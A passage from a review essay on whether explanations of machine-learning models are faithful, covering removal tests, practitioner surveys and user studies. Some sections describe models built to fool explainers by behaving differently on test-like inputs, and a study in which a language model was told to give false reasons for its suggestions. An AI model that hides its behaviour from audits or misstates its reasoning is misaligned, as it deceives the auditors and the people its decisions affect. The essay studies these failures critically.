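Most of the pairs behind the last figures are ties, because deleting one word rarely changes a decision. Ties count as failures, so the figures don't mean that the test favours random numbers. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only about five runs of the model each. Two other tests had similar or slightly lower diagnosticity but needed one run per word, or 87 on average.

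Their method assumes that explainers are nearly always more faithful than random numbers. This is plausible on average, but it means that the evaluation of the tests partly relies on trusting the explainers they are supposed to check. Telling an explainer from random numbers is also easier than choosing between two good explainers. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have almost the same diagnosticity, yet they disagree about the loan applicant.

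*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises diagnosticity by hiding part of the model's numerical representation of a word, in proportion to the word's importance, instead of deleting the word entirely. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for a version of comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for a version of sufficiency. The tests still ranked the explainers differently.

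A stricter approach is to create explanations whose relative faithfulness is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for written explanations by editing the model, so that researchers have independent grounds to say which of two explanations fits it. This avoids relying on existing explainers, but it works only if the edit changes the model's reasoning as intended.

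Barr and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness on sets of attributions whose order of faithfulness was known. They started with the exact attributions for a simple linear model, which are each feature's value multiplied by its coefficient, and made them less faithful by shuffling a growing share of them between cases. Ablation scores worsened steadily, as they should. The topological measure could not distinguish the correct attributions from a set in which half were shuffled, and the prediction gap did not follow the known order either.

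Even this result may not be due only to faulty measurement. Suppose a feature has a value of 0 and a large coefficient. It contributes nothing to the output, so its exact attribution is 0. But adding noise to it changes the output a lot, so it would rank as important by the prediction gap. The "correct" order ranks features by their contributions, while the prediction gap comes closer to measuring sensitivity to noise.

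### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests also produce inputs unlike the training data, because features in real data depend on each other. If a tester replaces a 22-year-old applicant's short credit history with the average for all applicants, the result may be a 22-year-old with 15 years of credit. Training fits a model to real cases and doesn't determine how it should score an impossible one. Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment showed how much this can matter for images.

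Tests also disagree because each way of removing a feature produces a different kind of strange input. Tomsett and colleagues ran the same most-important-first test twice, replacing pixels with the average colour and then with random colours. For the four explainers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.58 and 0.77. Painting the pixels along an edge with the average colour weakens the contrast but leaves the edge visible, while random colours destroy more of the edge. Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which replacement will keep an image close to what the network has learned.

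A tester might replace the deleted value with one that fits the applicant's other features. This keeps the input realistic but changes what the test measures. The model in the earlier example relies on income and ignores tax payments. If the tester deletes the income and estimates a replacement from the tax payments, the new figure will be close to the old one and the score will barely change, so income will look unimportant even though the model uses nothing else. Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice for SHAP, where fixed and realistic replacements generally give different values if the features are correlated. Choosing a replacement therefore involves both avoiding unrealistic inputs and deciding whether to credit a feature with information that other features also carry.

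### A model built to fool the explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can deliberately exploit strange inputs to hide a model's discrimination. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of real cases, and these copies often look different from real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and built it into a model with two sets of rules. The model used a sensitive feature, such as race, to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide cases that looked altered. It therefore discriminated against real people, while the explainers mostly tested its harmless behaviour. LIME's explanations usually named the harmless feature as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack often worked on it too.

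Removal tests may not detect this, because they also use altered inputs. Suppose a lender's model denies real applicants based on their neighbourhood, but scores artificial-looking inputs on credit history alone, giving 0.9 for a short history and 0.1 for a long one. A real applicant with a short credit history from a neighbourhood the model rejects gets 0.9 because of the neighbourhood, but the explainer attributes the score to credit history.

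Removing the credit history makes the application look artificial, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only the credit history also makes the application look artificial, but the score stays at 0.9, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. Removing the neighbourhood doesn't change the score. The explanation gets excellent results on both tests, but it is wrong about how the model treats real applicants.

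Agreement between tests is therefore weak evidence if they all depend on the same kind of input. Comparing real applicants who differ mainly in neighbourhood would be more likely to expose this lender. Reading the model's code would also be more likely to do so, if the lender allowed it.

Different tests can miss the same failure even when no one intends to deceive. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* studies graph neural networks that produce an explanation as part of each prediction. Many of these networks can be as accurate as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their labels, and most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

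### What a developer can conclude

When tests conflict, a developer can first look for measurement errors. If the ranking of explainers changes when the developer repeats a test with new random draws, the test needs more draws or is too unstable to use. If the ranking changes with the replacement value, each result holds only for the value used. If a random ranking or an edge detector scores higher than the real explainers, the test may be measuring something other than faithfulness. Running the test on a model whose workings are known also helps.

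If the tests still disagree after these checks, they are probably measuring different things. The developer can then report separately that the missed payment was enough for a denial and that removing it alone would not have changed the score. The developer cannot conclude from these results that "missed payment" is a more or less faithful rationale than "short credit history" without saying in what respect.

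Averaging the tests doesn't avoid this choice. If we subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so that higher is better, "short credit history" scores −0.2 and "missed payment" scores −0.3. If we count sufficiency twice, "missed payment" ranks first, with −0.6 against −0.7. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which the developer has to justify by what the explanation is for. The developer should settle this before seeing the scores, since otherwise it is easy to pick the test that favours a preferred explainer.

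Tests that disagree about which rationale is best can still agree that another is worse. An explainer that attributed the decision to the applicant's postal code, which the loan model ignores, would get a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.8. "Short credit history" scores better on both tests, so however we weight them, the developer can reject the postal code without deciding which of the other two rationales is best.

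## Do the people who build models check faithfulness?

Tests of faithfulness help only developers who think to question an explanation. Bove and colleagues write that machine-learning practitioners often overlook faithfulness, citing *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). That study shows that data scientists trust explanations too readily and often misread them, which is related to overlooking faithfulness but not the same.

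### Data scientists and misleading charts

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into a task and watched 11 data scientists attempt it. Each participant received census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for understanding the model.

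Five participants used SHAP to explain a complicated model made of many decision trees. The other six had a generalized additive model, which has one curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values. Anyone can plot the curves and read the model directly, so it doesn't need a post-hoc explainer.

To create one of the problems, Kaur and colleagues replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average for the dataset, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The models learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

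| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

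The scoring was lenient, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants were still confident, and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the SHAP value. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described this axis on charts explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so on each of the other two types, charts of one feature and charts summarising the whole model. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's prediction or the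 correct answer.

A person who misreads a number can't test whether it is correct. In the loan model, for example, SHAP gives the missed payment a value of 0.25. Someone who thinks this means the score would fall by 0.25 if the missed payment were removed would run the model without it, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the SHAP value was wrong.

Kaur and colleagues also used the survey to test false explanations. They showed about half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were no less confident in the explanations than those who saw the real charts, but they were less confident in the model. They seem to have believed the charts and blamed the model for what the charts showed. Few people in either group voiced suspicion about the tools, and about two thirds of all participants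 leaned towards deploying the model.

### Does this show that practitioners overlook faithfulness?

The false charts are the study's best evidence for Bove and colleagues' claim, because they were unfaithful and hardly anyone suspected them. But the participants could not have tested the charts, because they saw only images and printed results and had no access to the model. The survey therefore shows that people rarely think to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't show what they would do if they could run the model.

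The 11 participants in the observed sessions had access to the model, but Kaur and colleagues recorded whether they found problems with the data, not whether they checked the explanations. After comparing averages in the dataset, one participant reported that the result "says the same thing as SHAP about Age" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The participant had compared the explanation with the data, which contained the same fault, rather than with the model.

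Much of the misplaced trust was not caused by unfaithful explanations. The participant who mistakenly accepted the spike at 38 was using the additive model, whose charted curve is part of the model itself. The model was faulty, but it really did favour people aged 38, so the chart was accurate and a faithfulness test would have found nothing wrong.

A later, larger experiment supports the same point. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data, again with ages altered to 38. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to find or write code for any they wanted. The other groups had charts from an additive model, charts from SHAP, or one of two interactive tools built on these methods.

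| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model, charts | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP, charts | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Additive model, interactive tool | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| SHAP, interactive tool | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

Kaur and colleagues think the charts encouraged people to settle for an answer that seemed good enough. Participants without ready-made explanations read more documentation and wrote more code. Across the groups, people who were less confident in their answers and more suspicious of errors in the data tended to answer more accurately, though these correlations were modest.

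The design may exaggerate the harm done by explanations. Each question included a wrong answer that would look right to someone glancing at the charts, and participants without the charts were less likely to be misled by it. But this doesn't easily explain why participants did no better with the additive models than with SHAP. If unfaithful explanations had caused the errors, participants with the additive models should have done better, because they were reading the model directly.

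The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often people check faithfulness, but it suggests one reason they might not. If a chart seems to answer their question in four minutes, they have little reason to spend another twenty testing it.

### What data scientists do when explainers disagree

When two explanations of the same output conflict, it is hard to avoid asking whether either is true, a question that someone with only one explanation may never ask. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports how data scientists respond to such conflicts. Of 25 interviewed at technology and financial companies, 22 said they almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

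Using several explainers is a partial check, but they can agree and all be wrong, as when a discriminatory model fools both LIME and SHAP. It also helps little when they disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial where one explainer counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial. The interviewee would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second. That is sensible if one knows which explanation is right, but the interviewee mentioned no way to find out.

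In a separate exercise, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores. When they thought that two explanations disagreed, they said which they would rely on and why. There were three main kinds of reason:

- One explainer was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuitions better (32%).
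- LIME and SHAP are the right explainers for data in tables (23%).

An appeal to theory could be a good reason if the theory guarantees something relevant about the model. Intuition can only show that an explanation is plausible. However, these participants, like those in the survey with false charts, had no model to run, so they had to decide without a test.

Their answers about their own work are more informative. Of the 19 participants who used explainers and answered whether they encountered such disagreements in practice, 14 said yes. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite explainer or the one with the best documentation. Five had no method, and one hoped that researchers would "provide some guidance". Only two proposed measuring something like fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore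 represents 12 of 14 people.

### How practitioners say they check explanations

These studies don't show whether practitioners care about faithfulness. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who explain language models, ten from industry and five from universities. All of them had used LIME, SHAP or both. They named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements for a useful explanation. One academic wanted an explanation that "actually reflects what the model does".

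Eleven of the 15 said existing explainers did not meet their needs. Their complaints included slow computation and poorly maintained software, so not all of this dissatisfaction was about faithfulness. But evaluation was a common difficulty. Interviewees said the field had no agreed measures and no benchmarks for comparing explainers.

Some of them also regretted the shortage of explanations written or marked by people, which they wanted to use as the correct answers in a test. Such a test would measure plausibility rather than the faithfulness they valued. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the explainer with the lowest comprehensiveness would have scored best on it.

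The most direct evidence on whether people check faithfulness comes from *Position*, in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who had used post-hoc explainers how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations in a recent project. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they evaluated correctness | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44%) |
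| Carried out sanity checks relevant to the subject | 13 (38%) |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (12%) |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 (15%) |
| Did not check, and was unsure whether they were correct | 3 (9%) |

About a quarter of respondents therefore did not check. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this alarming, but how the others checked is just as important. The most common method, comparison with expert knowledge, tests whether an explanation agrees with what experts already believe. A loan officer who believes that missed payments matter most would reject SHAP's ranking for the loan applicant, which puts credit history first, even though SHAP's values are exact. The same officer might accept an explanation that cites missed payments even if the model actually decides by neighbourhood.

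User studies don't compare an explanation with the model either, unless the participants have to predict what the model will do. Sanity checks might, depending on what the respondents did. Quantitative measures are the most likely to test faithfulness, but not all of them do, and the survey results don't show which ones people used. It seems that roughly a third of this group may have run a standard test of faithfulness, and the true share could be lower.

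The survey was small, and about 71% of respondents worked at universities and only 18% in industry, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary developers at banks or hospitals. People who answer a survey about explanations have also probably thought about them more than most.

### Do researchers test their own explainers?

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method. One in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, which usually means a few examples that look right. One in five evaluated explanations with users.

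A third of the papers offered only examples that look right, which are evidence of plausibility but can't distinguish a faithful explainer from one that merely pleases its readers. Not all of the others tested faithfulness either. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 12 properties of a good explanation, including faithfulness (which they call "correctness"), the explanation's size, and its agreement with what users already believe. A paper that measured only size would have had a quantitative evaluation but no test of faithfulness.

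A more recent count by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers faithfulness directly. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models, from three leading machine-learning conferences. On average, 56% of the papers claimed to test the faithfulness of explanations experimentally, while only 11% claimed to include a user study.

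These figures count what papers claim, not how good their tests were. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations, and half were mainly about models designed to be readable, so the share among papers on post-hoc explainers could be well above or below 56%.

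The two reviews also cover different conferences, so comparing them doesn't show that user studies have halved. At two other conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, one on computer vision and one on language, just under 20% of the papers claimed a user study, close to the earlier figure of one in five.

Even so, machine learning researchers claim to test faithfulness about five times as often as they claim to run user studies. Their tests can still mislead, because the researchers who introduce an explainer usually also choose how to test it, and different tests can favour different explainers. Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard procedure for evaluating explanations and no agreement about which measures to use.

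### Ignorance, missing tests or lack of incentive

People who build models might not check faithfulness because they don't realise that an explanation can be false, because they have no test they can use, or because they have nothing to gain from testing. Teaching could help with the first problem and better tests with the second, but neither would do much to make developers test explanations if their employers and customers never ask whether the explanations are true.

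The evidence is strongest for the lack of a usable test. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, one of the two most common difficulties. Only eight had made no check, so several apparently used a check they weren't sure was good. The interviews about language models and the answers about conflicting explainers suggest the same thing. Most of these people knew explanations could be wrong and wanted help judging them.

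Tests of faithfulness do exist. Some, such as comprehensiveness, take little computation, and free software can calculate many of the published measures. Developers may not have heard of these tests, or may know several and be unsure which to trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that practitioners ignore the existing measures because nobody has shown that they matter in practice. This is plausible, but their survey did not ask why people had not used a measure.

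Ignorance is probably a more common reason for not checking among people who use explainers but don't study them. The participants who saw false charts and doubted the model did not seem to consider that the charts might be wrong. Three of the data scientists who reported no disagreements between explainers said that they had not really paid attention. But even a developer who knows that explanations are sometimes unfaithful may accept one because it looks reasonable. The five survey respondents who made no check accepted the explanations because they matched their expectations.

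The evidence about incentives is indirect. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. One consultant told Dhaini and colleagues that explanations were needed to "reassure the clients". A plausible explanation can reassure a client whether or not it is faithful, and a test might reveal a problem that the developer would have to disclose or fix. But 18 of the 34 survey respondents wanted to debug or improve their models. They have a reason to care about faithfulness, because a false explanation could lead them to look for the fault in the wrong place.

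None of these studies varied what people stood to gain from checking. In the 2024 experiment, everyone who finished received a $25 gift card however well they did, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying for accuracy might have improved the results. To find out whether incentives are the main obstacle, researchers would have to give developers a test they understand and can easily run, then see how many use it without being asked.

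## Can readers tell when an explanation is unfaithful?

Readers usually can't tell, because they would have to compare the explanation with the model, and they don't know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. So if we ask people how good an explanation is, their answers measure its plausibility.

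Partial knowledge is sometimes enough to tell that an explanation is unfaithful. A loan applicant who never gave the lender a postal code can reject an explanation that cites one, and someone who can run the model can change a feature and see whether the prediction changes. But most readers have only the explanation, so they can't make either check.

Bove and colleagues claim that users often overlook faithfulness, but they base this on Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists, so evidence about other readers has to come from elsewhere.

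### Readers who are shown a faithfulness score

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked whether people's trust in a model depends on an explanation's faithfulness or on its alignment with prior knowledge, meaning its agreement with what they already believe about the subject. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

- **Male and female monarch butterflies.** The researchers taught the difference to the students but not the doctors, which made the students the experts.
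- **Monarch and viceroy butterflies.** They taught both groups, so everyone was an expert.
- **Pneumonia and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.** They taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images. Participants classified an image themselves, then saw a heat-map with a faithfulness score and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, is the share of altered copies of the image on which the explanation, used as a simple model, gives roughly the same output as the real model. Participants had received instructions on how to read this score.

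The models were fictitious, and the researchers drew the heat-maps in Adobe Illustrator. Each heat-map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and was given a very high score, such as 0.95, or a very low one, such as 0.05. The researchers told participants that every image involved a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

The table shows how much the average recommendation rose in the two tasks that had both laypeople and experts.

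| Task and group | Relevant heat-map, when the score is high | Relevant heat-map, when the score is low | High score, when the heat-map is relevant | High score, when the heat-map is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, laypeople | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Butterflies, experts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, laypeople | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, experts | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

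Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts on agreement with what they know. The evidence about experts is fairly strong. A relevant heat-map raised their trust by a statistically significant amount in all eight tests, counting both groups in the monarch and viceroy task.

The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four effects of the score was significant (0.80), and neither of the two effects in the X-ray task was. In that task, the score affected the doctors more than the students.

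The paper also misstates its threshold for significance. It gives 0.0001 as the result of dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, 36, but the correct result is about 0.0014. The results marked as significant are consistent with the correct threshold. Under the stated one, the only significant result for laypeople and three of the eight for experts would not be significant.

The analysis was also meant to include only laypeople who had classified all four images wrongly and experts who had classified all four correctly. Someone guessing between two answers has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong, yet the published averages and test statistics fit groups of 20 and 22 laypeople, nearly all of those who took part. Unless participants could also answer "don't know", the analysis probably didn't apply the filter as described.

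A more basic limitation is that the study showed participants the faithfulness score, which readers of real explanations rarely get. It therefore tests whether people use such a score, not whether they can detect unfaithfulness without one.

The experts had good reason to care about the heat-maps. If a faithful heat-map shows that a model relies on the background of an X-ray, a doctor should reject the model. But a heat-map with a faithfulness score of 0.05 reveals little about the model, so it was a mistake to give such heat-maps much weight. The experts made this mistake. Across their four groups, a relevant heat-map with a low score still had 61 to 90% of the effect it had with a high score. One doctor dismissed the faithfulness score, writing that the heat-map was more important "than any F value stats".

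Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly" focus on faithfulness, but a high faithfulness score alone is not a reason to recommend a model. The score means that the reader can believe the heat-map, and the heat-map may show that the model is bad.

### A biased model with an acceptable explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, gave readers no such help. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

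The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. The model consisted of if-then rules that people could read directly, so the researchers could measure how much people would trust it if they knew how it worked. They also produced three explanations of the model, each a different set of if-then rules that imitated its decisions. Then 41 of the original students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

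| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences are very large. Participants' written reasons also suggest that they based their decisions mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

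The explanations could leave out race and still match the model because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses the permitted one makes the same decisions as a rule that uses the prohibited one.

However carefully they read, the law students could not have learned from the first or third explanation that the model used race. A developer who compared only the outputs would also have accepted both, because that comparison doesn't test whether the model used race.

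Six more of the law students could explore the model interactively, for instance by checking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because these readers could look for the problem that worried them. Exploration works less well for faults that nobody expects. Few people would have thought to check how Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of religious messages handled the word "Posting".

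### Explanations with no content

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether people respond similarly to explanations from computers. "Placebic" explanations look like explanations but contain no information. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, a placebic one or none. People trusted the system about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. But with 30 people and three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

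Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several studies of placebic explanations. In one, these explanations increased trust when people thought the explanation came from a human but not when they thought it came from a machine. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they were given a placebic explanation than when they were given none.

Some studies have found that bad explanations make people less likely to follow an AI's advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people advice from an AI and asked them to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants also saw "bogus" explanations, which were designed to be plausible but had little to do with how the AI reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI, and participants in general preferred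 their own intuitions.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones for classifiers of different accuracy. Neither kind raised people's reported trust, but the study also recorded how often people changed their own answers after seeing the classifier's. By this measure, a classifier with 76% accuracy gained the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

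So readers do sometimes react to an unfaithful explanation. But random explanations also look like nonsense, so a reader who rejects them may be judging only plausibility. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found evidence of this in an image classification experiment. Participants underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans, whatever accuracy they had observed. Readers who judge this way will catch some unfaithful explanations but will also penalise faithful explanations of models that work in unfamiliar ways.

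### Faithful explanations that people misread

Even when an explanation is faithful, readers may not know what it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. To guarantee that the explanations were faithful, they used two models that people can read directly, a small decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease.

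Participants saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only the first statement could be judged true or false from the explanation. One explanation was a bar chart showing how important each feature was to the model. The chart did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right response to "increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk" was "cannot infer".

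| Explanation | Correct on what it contained |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction | 85% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

When asked about what the explanations left out, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% were correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The two charts, which people understood best, were among the explanations they most often over-interpreted. People who wrongly thought that an explanation showed whether the second statement was true were more confident than those who saw that it didn't.

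Some people may have wrongly marked the statement as true because they already knew that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes. That would still be a misreading, because the question was about what the explanation showed.

The same thing could happen when the loan applicant is told that a longer credit history would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6. The applicant may conclude that credit history matters most, although fixing the other two problems together would have lowered the score further, to 0.4. The counterfactual would still pass any test of faithfulness.

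Some professionals suspect that explanations leave things out. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice* and showed them examples of three kinds of explanation. The clinicians tended to prefer feature importance scores because they were quick to understand, but some distrusted them for the same reason, and one asked, "is it really then that simple?"

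Readers can reasonably ask whether an explanation is too simple, but this doesn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, since both can look too simple. Röber and colleagues warn that a simple explanation may hide details that would have raised doubts, especially when it matches what a clinician expects. Three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust said they automatically trust a device once it has been tested, certified and approved, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. These clinicians would be relying on someone else to have checked the explanations.

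### Explanations written by language models

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to write headlines. Each suggested headline came with a different style of explanation or none. For two of the styles, the researchers had told the model to give a false reason for its suggestion.

When people rated each response separately, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the deliberately false explanations lower. Comparing responses seems to help, although people usually see only one at a time. But Sharma and colleagues did not verify that the other explanations were faithful. Participants may have ranked the false explanations lower because they were worse written or less relevant, without detecting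 that they misdescribed the model.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some kind of explanation. After each problem, these four groups said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

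| Explanation | Rated helpful |
|---|---|
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 56.5% |

The highest-rated explanations came from a model that had not produced the answers and was told to argue for them. These explanations might have matched the first model's reasoning by chance, but participants had no way of knowing whether they did. The reasoning text may not be faithful either, so participants did not necessarily rank the explanations in reverse order of faithfulness. Still, the ratings show that people can feel they understand how a model reached an answer even when the explanation was not based on that process.

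Palod and colleagues also conclude that such explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their figures only partly support this. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60% with no explanation to 74% with the one-sided argument, while acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54% to 58%. The wrong-answer figures are each based on about 100 judgements, so the four-point difference could easily be chance.

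Accepting a wrong answer is also different from failing to notice an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give a wrong answer and accurately describe the faulty reasoning behind it. A reader who spots the error has then judged the answer rather than the explanation's faithfulness, and may have spotted it because the explanation was faithful.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested readers' understanding of a model more directly. They used the reasoning that two models had written before answering school mathematics problems. People often read such text as an account of how the model works, although it is not a post-hoc explanation. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. Eighty people tried to pick which of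 four sentences had changed the later one when deleted.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Agreement among participants was therefore weak evidence that they were right.

Part of the difficulty comes from how Levy and colleagues define dependence. In one example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice is a sentence in which the model says it will break the problem down step by step, rather than the sentence that gives the length of the sprints. Without the correct sentence, the model starts what it writes next differently, but it has not necessarily lost the length, which appears elsewhere. Readers who look for the source of a fact will get this question wrong,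 even though they may understand the arithmetic. The experiment shows that people cannot predict what the model will write next after a deletion, which is a narrower failure than not understanding its reasoning.

### Trust and satisfaction as measures of quality

A developer might test several explainers on users and keep the one those users trust most. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, that developer would have chosen the explanation that hid the model's use of race and added the features people wanted to see. The explanation that matched the model's decisions most closely would have come last. In Palod and colleagues' study, a developer who chose by how well people felt they understood the AI would have picked the explanations written by a different model.

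Low trust is just as hard to interpret. An explanation may be unpopular because it is false, because it is confusing, or because it accurately describes a bad model. The law students who saw race in the second explanation and refused to trust the model were using the explanation correctly. A developer who blamed the explainer for their distrust would have removed the most useful information in the explanation.

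Readers' ratings also depend on what they already know. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering a question, and found that users' trust did not always match the objective quality of the responses. Some participants ignored the explanations when they were confident they already understood the topic, so their ratings would have been much the same if the explanations had been false.

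Developers can still use trust and satisfaction ratings to learn whether people will use an explanation and whether they find it readable. The ratings may also help developers catch obvious nonsense.

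## Why should faithfulness be checked before user studies?

Readers' reactions cannot show whether an explanation is true of the model, so developers have to find out some other way. Bove and colleagues argue that they should do so before they assess anything else about the explanation. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Checking faithfulness is a purely technical task, so developers can do it without end-users.
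- The check is the basis for identifying and addressing any other problem with the explanation.
- Developers should therefore check faithfulness before everything else.

The premise about end-users shows only that developers can check faithfulness early, not that they should. Developers can also measure an explainer's running time without involving users, and nobody argues that this measurement has to come first. The premise is also open to doubt, because someone has to choose what the explanation must be right about. Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that other assessments depend on the assessment of faithfulness. Bove and colleagues spend only one sentence on that claim, but the rest of their paper, which classifies the ways explanations fail, contains good support for it.

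### Faulty explainers and erratic models

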